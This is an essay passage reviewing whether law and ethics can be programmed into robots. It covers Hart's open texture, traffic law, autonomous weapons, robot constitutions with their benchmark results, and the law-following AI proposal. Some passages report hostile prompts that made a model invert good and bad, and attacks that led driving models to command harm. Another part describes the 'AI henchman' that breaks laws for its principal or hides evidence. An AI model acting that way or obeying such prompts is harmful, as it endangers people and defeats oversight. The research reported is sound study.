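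It does so only if the legal part is as easy as he suggests, and he concedes that it may not be. He distinguishes a "rote" conception of law, in which judges and officials apply unambiguous rules literally, from a "deliberation" conception, in which they argue about what inherently ambiguous rules mean and whether they fit the case. Under the deliberation conception, he expects robots to take over only the parts of law where the rules are nearly unambiguous, such as parking enforcement and income tax. He adds that even under the rote conception, a robot might need to be able to deliberate and justify itself as a person can, because knowing what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it.

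## The view that law and ethics cannot be fully programmed

MacIntosh concedes that officials may have to argue about what rules mean, and if they do, it is hard to see how a programmer could settle the meaning beforehand. Almost nobody denies that engineers can program some rules, such as a speed limit. Sceptics claim that law and ethics as a whole cannot be translated into code, because people apply rules using knowledge of their purposes and of the world that the rules leave out. Franklin (2012) reviewed fifty years of attempts to formalise legal reasoning and concluded that the obstacles were the same ones that make common sense hard to formalise. They are worst where legal reasoning draws on ordinary knowledge of the world, which a robot in a street or a kitchen needs constantly.

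A program that misses a few strange cases may still be good enough for the job, so it matters whether simple rules are also hard to program. Some evidence suggests that even rules as simple as a speed limit are.

### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but whether it forbids roller skates or a toy car is unclear. Hart said that such rules have an open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Their words clearly apply to some cases, but how they apply to cases nobody foresaw is not settled.

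*Fundamental Limits on Automation of Legal Reasoning* describes what is likely to happen when a programmer encodes the rule. The programmer decides that the program needs two inputs, whether the thing is a vehicle and whether it is in the park. Then someone asks about an ambulance. A human expert might realise that the statute or the purpose of the rule makes an exception for emergencies, and would ask whether this is an emergency vehicle. The program has no input for that, so it forbids the ambulance.

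The programmer can add entries for ambulances, bicycles and skates. Careful drafting can clarify how a rule applies to things people already know, but not to things that do not exist yet, such as a knee-high delivery robot when the park's sign went up in 1960. A judge would ask what the rule is for. If it is meant to protect children from fast traffic, a robot at walking pace may enter, but if it is meant to keep commerce off the grass, the robot should stay out. A robot that has only the word "vehicle" to apply cannot reason this way about itself.

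Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun applied the idea to robots in *Toward the Human-Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009). They were concerned with robots that have some autonomy and share unstructured places with people. Engineers cannot list and guard against every hazard in such places, as they can for industrial robots in isolated settings. The paper calls the resulting danger "open-texture risk". This extends Hart's term from words to machines, but the two uses overlap in practice because designers are unlikely to have written a clear rule for a situation they did not foresee. Weng, Chen and Sun proposed "safety intelligence", a set of restrictions on the robot's decisions that serves only to keep people safe, but doubted that anyone could build it on Asimov's Three Laws.

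Asimov's laws are still the best-known attempt to govern robots with a few general rules. They put avoiding harm to humans first, obeying humans second, and self-protection third. As worded in *The Robot's Dilemma* (Deng, 2015), the first law also forbids a robot to let someone come to harm by doing nothing. But the word "harm" is open-textured. A surgeon cuts people open to help them, and a robot that may not allow harm through inaction might have to take away a smoker's cigarettes.

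Asimov wrote about how his laws fail. In "Runaround", the 1942 story that introduced them, two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium. They give the order casually, so it has little force, while Speedy's makers have strengthened his self-protection because he was expensive. As he approaches the danger near the selenium pool, his drive to protect himself grows until it balances the order. He then runs in circles at that distance, breaking no law but bringing back no selenium. Anders Sandberg observed in *Law-abiding robots?* (2016), an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School, that such stories show rigid rules do not guarantee predictable behaviour, especially in machines that learn and reason. Fiction is weak evidence about engineering, but the car on Gerdes's street gets stuck in much the same way.

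Real designers have similar trouble writing rules for much smaller worlds. Pelican Crossing's *Coding ethics*, a column on the 2022 We Robot conference, describes an exercise in which participants received lists of the rooms, people and objects in a house and had to write rules for a robot servant that fetches things. In one set of rules, nobody could order the robot to take beer to the baby or chocolate to the dog. The columnist's group soon got stuck on who was in charge. The mother might run the household, or she might have dementia and live with a daughter who ran it. The right rule depended on which was true, and the group could not tell from the list of people.

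The other groups disagreed about whether to list what the robot must not do or what it may do. A list of bans that mentions beer may still let the robot bring the baby a pair of scissors, while a list of permissions that omits scissors will stop it from bringing them to an adult who wants to wrap a present. Unforeseen cases produce either side of the Catch-22, depending on which list the designers choose.

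### How much of a traffic code a car can follow

Traffic law ought to be one of the easier areas to program. Prakken (2017), in *On Making Autonomous Vehicles Respect Traffic Law*, a study of the Dutch rules, gives two reasons. Traffic is a fairly closed and predictable world compared with most of what the law governs, and drivers can coordinate only if the rules are clear. Even so, he found a considerable number of vague or open-textured terms. The provisions he discusses demand very different things of a car:

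| Dutch provision | What a car needs in order to follow it |
|---|---|
| Be able to stop within the distance you can see to be clear | Its speed, its braking distance and the range of its sensors |
| Do not cut across military columns or motorised funeral processions | The ability to recognise what sort of procession a line of vehicles is |
| Follow the directions of authorised officials | The ability to tell a police officer from other pedestrians and to read gestures |
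| Use the hard shoulder of a motorway only in an emergency | A judgement about what counts as an emergency |
| Keep to the right as much as possible | A judgement about what is reasonable in the traffic around it |
| Do not cause danger or impede traffic | A judgement about the effects of any manoeuvre |

Prakken thought that cars could already meet the stopping rule, but he was much less hopeful that they could recognise the things traffic rules refer to. At the time, Google's car reportedly detected pedestrians as moving columns of pixels, so it might avoid hitting a police officer and still ignore the officer's signals. This part of his analysis is dated because machine perception has greatly improved. It was also never really an objection to programming the law, since the definition of a tunnel or a roundabout is usually precise, and a car that learns to recognise one can apply the rule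 as it stands.

Better cameras help less with provisions that require judgement. Read literally, a rule to keep to the right "as much as possible" would require a car to drive against the kerb. Prakken reads it as requiring drivers to keep as far to the right as is reasonable in the circumstances. That reading is sensible, but it makes the rule about reasonableness rather than position.

The ban on causing danger or impeding traffic has two functions. It forbids dangerous behaviour that no specific rule covers, and it creates an implicit exception to the specific rules when following them would itself endanger or obstruct people. A programmer who encodes a precise rule therefore has to add "unless obeying it would cause danger or impede traffic". As a result, every other rule, including those that looked easy to program, depends on the vaguest provision in the code.

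Driving cautiously does not avoid this problem. Google had capped its cars at 25 miles per hour on roads with a 35 limit. Police stopped one under a Californian rule against impeding normal traffic when it was doing 24 with a queue behind it. Prakken says the same driving would breach the Dutch ban.

He also examines Dutch accident liability law, which almost always holds motorists liable to people who are not in motor vehicles. Because drivers bear this risk, they can learn something about how to drive from the liability rules even where no traffic rule applies. In one case, a court remarked that cyclists without lights are not unusual after dark in a city like Amsterdam. To drive carefully, an autonomous car therefore has to anticipate certain kinds of lawbreaking by others and account for where they are common.

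Prakken compares three ways of designing a car that obeys the law. Engineers can build it so that unlawful behaviour cannot occur, and check the design before the car drives. Makers of ordinary machines work this way, but they have to predict the inputs, so the check becomes less useful as the surroundings become less predictable. Alternatively, the car can reason on the road with an explicit model of the law, but it must then interpret the law's vague terms itself. Or engineers can train it on many cases and test the result. Training does not offer a full guarantee, and Prakken suspects that for robots in daily life it might amount to solving the whole problem of common sense, though he thinks it more realistic for modest systems.

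He does not conclude that the task is hopeless. Most situations a car meets are legally routine, it faces no opposing lawyer, and it has less need than a court to justify each decision. But he thinks that even a good model of the law should only guide the car, as one influence among several. In one of his examples, which is nearly identical to Gerdes's street, a car passes a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden and nothing is coming. He calls this illegal but socially acceptable. It is arguably lawful under the Dutch rules, because a car that waits impedes the traffic behind it. Whoever programs the car has to settle that question before the car is sold, while a lawyer can leave it open until a case comes up.

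### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested whether a rule as simple as a numerical speed limit leaves room for interpretation. They recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius during an hour's commute and compiled the speed limits along the route. They gave both datasets to 52 programmers, who each worked separately to write a program that found violations and issued mock tickets.

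According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. One group was told to implement the letter of the law, and another its intent, which meant tolerating minor infractions. The third received a spoken briefing and a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed for accuracy.

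The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. A later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), puts the upper end at more than 500 tickets for the one-hour trip, on a route where a driver would pass at most two police cars. The specification reduced the differences within the group that had it, but did not remove them.

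A hypothetical example shows how this can happen without any errors in the code. Suppose the speed limit is 30 miles per hour and the sensor records 29, 31, 32, 30, 31, 29, 36, 37 and 29. A program that issues a ticket for every reading above 30 issues five. One that treats consecutive readings above the limit as a single offence issues three. With a tolerance of 5 miles per hour, this second program issues one ticket, and with a tolerance of 10 it issues none. If the sensor took readings twice as often, the first program would issue roughly twice as many tickets for the same driving. A programmer cannot determine which version is right from the speed limit alone.

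The researchers asked the programmers afterwards whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

The experiment is weaker evidence about robots that apply rules to themselves, because it concerned programs that police other people. A driverless car only has to avoid committing offences, so it never has to decide whether a minute of speeding counts as one offence or sixty. The students were also untrained in law, and the partial success of the specification suggests that a better one would have narrowed the spread further. The researchers recommended a body to set standards for such programs, which is at least as much an argument for careful programming as against it.

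The question of tolerance still applies. The researchers' car exceeded the speed limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit. A car that must never exceed 30 has to aim somewhat lower, and the law does not specify how much lower. A precise definition also does not guarantee that the machine measures the right thing. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a robotic car that slides through a stop sign on snow but records that it stopped, because its wheels were no longer turning. They also imagine one that drives at 15 miles per hour on a motorway because a repair crew left behind an electronic roadworks sign.

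They argue more broadly that legislators wrote many laws expecting people to enforce them with some leniency. If everyone involved expects the police to ignore a driver doing 33 in a 30 zone, a program that treats 30 as absolute arguably applies a rule that nobody meant to make. This seems right for tickets but less convincing for a robot's own driving. Police are lenient partly because people cannot hold a speed precisely, and a machine can usually do so much better. Keeping a driverless taxi to 30 delays its passengers by a minute or two and punishes nobody. The argument is stronger for exceptions that do not depend on human imprecision, such as speeding to get a dying passenger to hospital. Courts can hear a plea of necessity after the event, but programmers have to provide for it beforehand.

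### Rules that depend on other rules

The law of war is harder to program than traffic law because its rules are more abstract and less uniform. In *LAWS and the Law*, Kevin Schieman (2022), who teaches at West Point, considers Arkin's argument that armies should build autonomous weapons if those weapons would follow the law better than soldiers do. Schieman grants that better compliance would be a good reason to build them, but he suspects people underestimate how much following the law involves because they do it so easily themselves. He identifies three difficulties.

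One obstacle to programming law and ethics is the variety of rules. "If the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right" is a complete instruction for a simple computer, and anyone who understands it knows how to apply it. "You should always treat people with respect" covers countless situations without describing any of them. Laws fall at various points between these extremes. Rules also differ in whether they require, forbid or permit an action. In chess, white must make the first move, but a player whose pieces are in the right position may choose whether to castle. A legal machine would have to handle all three kinds of rule at every level of abstraction, and no single way of encoding them is likely to suit them all.

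A different problem is that the meaning of a rule's words can shift. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets, the article could be very restrictive or restrict hardly anything. Schieman cites psychological research in which people's judgements of what is reasonable depended on social norms and context, so the same article could require different things in different communities. Similarly, when he tells his son not to hit people, he means something like "never hit a person unless they are physically harming you", and even that leaves out much of what he would want the boy to consider.

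The third difficulty, which he calls global reasoning, is that one can rarely apply a rule without considering others. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". Lawyers take this to prohibit assassination, as a US Army manual of 1956 states, though few people would guess that on first reading. Rules can also conflict. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency wars, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving life-saving care, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. An unmarked car collecting the wounded does the work that the emblem is meant to protect, even though it lacks the emblem.

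Some of these examples are harder for a robot than others. Military lawyers can settle the meaning of "treacherously" beforehand and give the machine a plain ban on assassination, so it never has to interpret the original text. Much of the variety among rules is also manageable, since a weapon with a narrow task needs only the few rules that apply to it. The car with the wounded is harder because whether to spare it depends on what the people around it are doing at that moment, which no lawyer can examine in advance. Arkin's governor would apply whichever rule of engagement its operators had entered.

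Schieman has some sympathy for the reply that lawful behavior is enough, whether or not the machine follows the law in any deeper sense. But he worries that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would learn something very close to the ban on targeting civilians without learning the ban itself, and that nobody could be sure where the two differed.

### Distinction and proportionality

The debate about war has focused on whether a machine can apply distinction and proportionality. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who gave three reasons to doubt that a machine can apply distinction: existing sensors are inadequate, robots do not understand context, and programmers would struggle to translate the legal definitions of "civilian" and "combatant" into code.

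The problem with sensors is likely to shrink as technology improves. The other two are harder to solve because the legal categories depend on what people are doing and why. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Either change can happen while a person's clothing stays the same. A man digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb or clearing a ditch, and even a perfect image would not show which. A soldier may not know either, but can consider the time of year, the habits of local farmers and what happened on that road last week. A program can do the same only if someone thought to supply that information or the machine can determine for itself that it is relevant.

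Proportionality also requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. The number of civilian deaths that would be excessive for destroying a bridge depends on the bridge's military value, which depends on the commander's plan and may change within hours. Lawyers commonly ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available. Kwik and colleagues' formula needs a threshold p for the ratio of harm to advantage, but no treaty contains such a number. The sceptics infer that the rule requires judgement, which code can imitate only by fixing the answer beforehand. The International Committee of the Red Cross is among those who want people to keep making such decisions.

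Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier. Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, in *Beyond the Ban* (2022), argue that the debate plays down human limitations. Heller, an international lawyer, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics assume a soldier who perceives the world accurately, reasons well, is immune to anger and fear, and reliably acts on that reasoning. Decades of psychological research suggest that people are not like this, least of all in combat. Heller expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with humanitarian law better than soldiers do. An article in the *Texas National Security Review* in December 2025 also objects that critics hold machines to a standard that humans do not meet.

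Schieman answers that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires of them, while machines so far do not. It is unclear how much this should matter. A soldier's understanding does not help a civilian whom the soldier shoots in a panic. It may matter more in situations that nobody prepared for, where a person who knows the purpose of a rule can still work out what to do.

Heller's reply seems stronger for distinction than for proportionality. Distinction judgments usually have a factually correct answer, so investigators could compare the errors of machines and soldiers in similar conditions, at least in exercises where they know who is a combatant. Proportionality judgments have no comparable answer to check against, and experienced commanders can disagree about the same strike. A test might show that a machine agrees with most commanders, or is more consistent than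 they are, without showing that the machine or the commanders are right.

Anyone who makes this reply also concedes something to the sceptics. A weapon that follows a crude approximation of the law might kill fewer civilians than frightened nineteen-year-old soldiers do. That would be a serious argument for using it, but it would not show that anyone had programmed the law. The remaining dispute is whether the approximation is close enough, which could easily be true for attacking warships in the open sea but not for searching houses.

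### Restraint that the law does not require

Suppose that the engineers succeeded, and a weapon applied every rule of humanitarian law more accurately than any soldier. Shany and Shereshevsky think there would still be a strong reason to object to it. They accept for the sake of argument that such weapons may be more precise, and base their case on the structure of the law. Put in steps, it runs as follows:

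1. Humanitarian law permits the use of force against legitimate targets but does not oblige anyone to use it.
2. Human soldiers can therefore hold back when the law would let them kill, and this freedom helps to keep war humane.
3. An autonomous weapon systematically applies force to the full extent that the law allows.
4. Its use can therefore conflict with the humanitarian ethos behind the law, even if it never breaks a rule.

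George Orwell wrote that, while fighting in the Spanish Civil War, he chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench in full view, holding up his trousers with both hands. The soldier was a lawful target, but holding up his trousers made him look to Orwell like a fellow creature rather than a Fascist. No rule required Orwell to spare him, and it is difficult to imagine anyone writing a rule for such a case.

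Shany and Shereshevsky connect this freedom with human dignity and use it to support a legal requirement of meaningful human control over lethal weapons. They find some basis for the requirement in the general principles of humanitarian law and a firmer one in human rights law. Humanitarian law normally takes precedence in battle because it is more specific, but they argue that human rights law might take precedence for concerns that nobody anticipated when states codified humanitarian law.

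The premise that a machine uses all the force it is allowed is the easiest to attack, because that is a design choice. Engineers could program a weapon to spare lone soldiers who pose no threat, or to attack only when the military advantage is large. A robot with Arkin's governor already fires only if its orders oblige it to, which rules out many attacks that the law would permit. But this design also illustrates the objection, because the robot must fire once an attack passes the governor's checks, while the law would let a soldier choose not to. More rules of restraint would save more people, but only in situations that someone had anticipated.

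But the freedom to depart from orders that let Orwell hold his fire also lets soldiers commit atrocities, and mercy may be rarer in war than the argument requires. If autonomous weapons are more precise, as Shany and Shereshevsky are willing to assume, then giving them up would mean more civilian deaths for the chance that some soldiers will spare some enemies. Whether that chance justifies the deaths depends on how often soldiers actually hold back, and nobody can learn that from the structure of the law.

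Arkin's design, in which the machine proposes only lawful attacks and a person can cancel any of them, is one way to try to keep both advantages. But if the operator has to review and approve every attack, the weapon is no longer autonomous.

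## The view that robots can learn to interpret rules

Most of the sceptics' examples assume that a programmer must settle what a rule means before the robot meets the case. The programmer who encoded the ban on vehicles in the park forgot about ambulances, so the program could not let one in. A robot that could read the sign in English and work out its purpose would depend much less on the programmer's foresight.

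Language models have made teaching robots to interpret rules a practical proposal. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of writing to predict text, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A vision-language model also accepts pictures. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that legal scholars used to assume computers could not work with open-textured language, and so imagined engineers translating statutes into code. They argue that progress in AI has undermined that assumption.

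### What a trained model adds

When asked in 2009 why they could not build Asimov's laws into robots, roboticists replied that the laws were in English, and "how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* to show what has changed. Their group at Google DeepMind gives robots rules in English and has a model interpret them.

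People who read the sign in the park already know what ambulances do and why towns keep cars off the grass. Nobody managed to write all such knowledge down for a computer, so Franklin found legal reasoning as hard to formalise as common sense. A model trained on a large share of what people have written, including statutes, judgments and arguments about both, learns much of this knowledge without anyone listing it. It can then connect a rule with a fact its designers never mentioned.

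The robot servant from the We Robot exercise shows the benefit. A model told to fetch what people ask for and keep everyone safe can keep scissors from the baby and still bring them to an adult, without a list of bans or permissions. In a similar example from Sermanet and colleagues, an instruction to pick up a chainsaw and cut the leg off a table is reasonable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dishes. They use the term "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints too numerous to list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

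This argument requires the model to be right often enough, including in cases nobody prepared it for, and researchers can test whether it is. The model does not have to understand law as a judge does. Schieman's worry still applies, though, because a model may have learned something very close to the ordinary meaning of "harm" without anyone knowing where the two differ.

### How the rules reach the robot

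In a typical design, the model receives images from the robot's cameras, a description of the robot's job, and any request from a person. It produces the next step in words, such as "pick up the cup by its handle", and a lower-level controller turns the words into joint movements. Some newer models output the movements directly. In both designs, the model does the planning in the robot's control loop.

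A robot constitution is a set of rules for such a model, written in ordinary language. The simplest way to use one is to put its text in the prompt, ahead of every request. Anyone can then read the rules, and edits take effect immediately. But the prompt also contains other text, including whatever a malicious user types, and a long constitution slows the robot down.

Engineers can also use the rules in training. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and the results become training data in place of human judgements. The trained model then tends to behave as the principles require without reading them each time. But changing a principle means more training, and nobody can find the rule in the trained model as they could find a line of code.

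The third possibility is a separate check, in which a second model receives the image, the proposed action and the constitution, and evaluates whether the action violates the rules. This is close to Arkin's ethical governor, with a learned model in place of the true-or-false statements. Sermanet and colleagues sketch a complete "safety brain" of this kind, isolated from the model that interacts with users, but they built only the checking step.

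Sermanet and colleagues tried the check on seven driving situations from earlier research in which attackers had got a model to issue dangerous commands, such as hitting a pedestrian or ignoring a stop sign. They assumed that the attack had already worked and passed each command to a second model. With no constitution and no special prompting, the second model caught five of the seven. It caught all seven when they also had it compare good and bad actions first and stressed that the scene was real. It also caught all seven with several of the constitutions, but missed one with a constitution of 768 rules. Seven cases are very few, and since every command was dangerous, a checker that blocked everything would have got a perfect score.

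Models can write the rules too. For each dangerous scene, Sermanet and colleagues had a model propose rules that would have prevented the harm, then merge thousands of these into a constitution. To improve a rule, the model generates a situation in which following it would go wrong, adds an amendment to cover it, and repeats. Asimov's First Law, for instance, would stop a robot surgeon from cutting a patient open to save his life, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm. This automates the search for forgotten exceptions like the ambulance, but after ten rounds the rules tend to be wordy and very general. "Minimise harm" covers more cases than "do not injure" but leaves more of the decision to the model that interprets it.

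### Two tests of robot constitutions

Two benchmarks from 2025 measure how often a model's verdicts match people's. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) built *SciFi-Benchmark* from 824 works, mostly science fiction along with some scientific books about AI. They had a language model recall moments when a machine made an important decision, describe each situation, and invent better and worse alternatives to what the machine did. In one question, the model being tested takes the place of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, when an astronaut asks it to open the pod bay doors.

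This produced 9,056 questions with more than 53,000 answers. Three people labelled only 264 of the answers, covering 51 questions from six works, including "Runaround". The main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed, which probably leaves out the hardest ones.

The ASIMOV benchmark, from the robot-constitutions paper, is closer to a robot's daily work. Its first set of questions starts with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote several possible roles for the robot in that scene, with good and bad instructions for each. A second set comes from American hospitals' injury reports. A model turned each accident into a choice somebody might have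 faced just before it, such as whether to use the guard on a vegetable slicer. The benchmark also contains dilemmas, some from the science-fiction set. Human voters supplied 1,140 labels in all.

Both studies mainly tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in 2024 and which much stronger models have since replaced. The researchers ran every test again with a hostile prompt that told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution if it had one. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human labels.

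| Rules given to the model | SciFi, normal | SciFi, hostile | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 23.3 | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0 | 70.9 | 85.1 | 65.1 |
| Three Laws, amended once | 95.8 | 45.0 | 83.0 | 56.5 |
| 128 rules from fiction, amended ten times | 91.5 | 92.3 | 85.8 | 81.4 |

In the most quotable result, the model scored 79.4 percent on the science-fiction questions without a constitution and 95.8 percent with one, reducing wrong verdicts from 39 to 8 out of 189. But without a constitution the model judged whether an action was desirable, and with one it judged whether the action violated the rules. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the second question is usually easier, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the constitution.

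The headline figure for ASIMOV, 84.3 percent, is an average across normal and hostile conditions for a different set of 128 rules, generated from images. Amendments had expanded this constitution to about 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel. In normal conditions, the model scored 87.7 percent with it, about four points higher than with no rules. On the hospital questions, the model did slightly worse with Asimov's laws than with no constitution, and best with a set of only six generated rules.

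The researchers compared 339 constitutions on one benchmark and 182 on the other, and with so many candidates, the top scorer will have done best partly by luck. A single amendment to Asimov's laws raised their score by almost five points on the fiction benchmark and lowered it by two on ASIMOV. The clearest effect was under the hostile prompt, where long, specific rules helped a great deal. This makes sense because a model can apply a rule like "do not leave the fenced area" without judging what is good.

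### From a verdict to a movement

Neither study needed a working robot for its main scores. Each question gives the model the relevant facts and signals that something may be wrong. A robot clearing a table, by contrast, must notice for itself, and in time, that a child has come within reach, and then stop its arm safely. A model that would give the right verdict when asked can still fail at any of these steps, and a two-second delay may make its verdict useless.

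A percentage score also doesn't show which way a model errs, so two models with the same score could fall on opposite sides of the Catch-22. In live trials over video calls, the model correctly allowed a participant to use a knife on a banana but not on a hand. In another trial it forbade cutting the banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also forbade cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues count the egg as a moral disagreement, not a mistake, which seems fair. A robot that forbids too much stalls, much like the car on Gerdes's street, while one that allows too much may injure someone.

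Some generated rules would require human involvement. One prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, and a rule in another constitution required it to obtain consent before any action. A robot that obeyed the second rule literally would not be autonomous under the definition used here. A sensible model might read the rule loosely, as a person would, but its makers would then be relying on the model to select which rules to read loosely, and it might select a rule about fire or knives.

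### Reading the traffic code at the wheel

Traffic law is a natural place to try this because much of it is already written in handbooks for human readers. A language model does not take "keep to the right as much as possible" to mean that the car should scrape along the kerb. When the car crosses a border or the law changes, the model can use the new text, and engineers do not have to encode the new rules first.

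In 2024 Boyi Li and colleagues presented LLaDA, a system in which a language model uses the local driver's handbook to adapt a driving plan to unfamiliar rules. The same year, Tianhui Cai and colleagues had a model retrieve the regulations relevant to a scene and separate binding rules from safety advice before judging which actions the car was allowed to take. That separation is useful for a text like the British Highway Code, which mixes legal duties with recommendations. Both systems worked largely on recorded or hypothetical scenes, so they are better evidence that a model can interpret traffic law than that a car can obey it on the road.

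In Gerdes's street example, whether learned interpretation helps depends on the traffic code. If the code has an exception for stationary obstructions, or a general duty not to impede traffic, a model might find a lawful way to pass that a programmer overlooked. If the code forbids crossing a double line and has no exceptions, the correct interpretation is that the car must wait. A car that crosses anyway has broken the rule, however reasonable the explanation. Learned interpretation therefore helps with vague or badly encoded rules, but not when a clear rule has a bad result.

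Speed is also a problem, because a moving car, unlike a stationary one, often doesn't have several seconds to consult the traffic code. It seems sensible to use a large model for questions that can wait, such as whether a road marked closed is really closed, and a faster, simpler system for braking.

### Law-following AI

Even a model that reads law well needs instructions about which laws to obey and what to do when its owner objects. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the most developed proposal for such instructions. They consider AI agents that could do anything a skilled person can do at a computer. They deliberately leave out robotics, but most of their questions apply equally to a robot that uses a language model to plan.

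O'Keefe and colleagues define a law-following AI by contrast with what they call an AI henchman. Both are loyal to their principal, the person or organisation they work for, but the henchman treats the law as a set of risks and breaks it whenever doing so serves the principal. It may still break the law only rarely, and they compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys traffic laws to avoid being stopped.

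O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, but not to obey literally every law. They rightly note that refraining from murder matters far more than refraining from jaywalking, but this ranking is less helpful for robots. Much of the law that a delivery robot encounters consists of minor traffic rules rather than laws against serious crimes, and breaking a traffic rule at the wrong moment can kill somebody. Each kind of robot would probably need its own list of priority laws.

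The agent should refuse illegal orders from its own principal, whether developer, deploying organisation or user. The case is strongest in government, where a human soldier or official may refuse an unlawful order but an agent that only obeys its principal would carry it out. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that officials should not entrust agents with government power until they have verified that the agents will obey the law even when instructed to break it.

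The legal duties would fall on the agent itself, even though it would have no rights. Leenes and colleagues argue instead that rules for robots really address people. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a system can reason about a law and adjust its behaviour, the law can sensibly require it to do so. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical evaluation of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a legal analogue in Spain's entities without legal personality.

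When the law is uncertain, an agent could act on its own best reading, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions. It could instead predict how a court would decide, which ties its conduct to a human authority. However, some rules rarely reach a court, and the prediction has to exclude improper influences. For example, an agent must not conclude that an act is lawful because it could hide the evidence or persuade a president to grant a pardon.

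The same restriction applies in Gerdes's street example. The agent has to predict what a court would decide if the case came before it, not whether anyone would enforce the rule. The police would probably ignore a car that crossed the line with nothing coming, but a car that crossed because nobody would prosecute would be using the same reasoning as the henchman.

An agent that is unsure about the law might also consult a human lawyer. O'Keefe and colleagues think it should sometimes do so, but that asking about every legal question would make it far less efficient. They expect specialised AI lawyers to give good advice at machine speed. They cite tests in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, applied legal rules to facts correctly about 82 percent of the time, and models have improved greatly since. An AI lawyer would let a robot keep working without human help, but the robot's compliance would then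 depend on the lawyer's reliability as well as its own.

They also do not demand perfect obedience. They say an agent should probably be able to take some actions that it predicts may be unlawful, partly because the law is often unclear and partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. One question they leave open is how much risk the agent may take, which is a large gap for a guarantee of compliance.

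O'Keefe published a first version of the idea online in 2022 as *Law-Following AI 1*. One reader objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway, so the real choice was between encoding the law and encoding what people want. O'Keefe and colleagues now answer that democratically enacted laws have a legitimacy that a developer's own choice of values lacks. This is a good reply where the law is democratic and reasonably complete. It is less persuasive for the nurse robot that has to choose between fetching a glass of water and helping a patient in distress, since no statute is likely to settle that choice.

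Scale is another difficulty, because if every agent follows the courts, one judge's mistaken ruling could change the behaviour of all of them at once, whereas human drivers would hear of it slowly and apply it unevenly. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of randomly chosen judges. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) record their ideas but are not meant to establish a consensus.

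### Knowing a rule and acting on it

The constitution benchmarks mainly test whether a model can correctly say what a rule requires when asked. A robot needs this knowledge, but it must also follow the rule during a task, when nobody is asking about it. Knowing a rule does not ensure compliance; most drivers who speed, for example, know the speed limit.

Hostile prompts can easily lead a model to give wrong answers even when it can identify the right ones. On the science-fiction questions, Gemini without a constitution matched the raters only 23.3 percent of the time under the hostile prompt, when guessing would have produced about 50 percent. A model can hardly score so far below chance unless it can identify the right answers.

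This is a problem for one conclusion that Sermanet and colleagues draw. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips because someone told it to make them. Gemini rejected that course when asked, which Sermanet and colleagues take as a sign that general intelligence naturally brings common sense, making Bostrom's scenario unlikely. The results do suggest that modern models seldom misunderstand an order so crudely. But Bostrom's claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and a test of which answers a model approves cannot establish which goals it pursues. Sermanet and colleagues list deception and hidden goals among the dangers their results do not cover.

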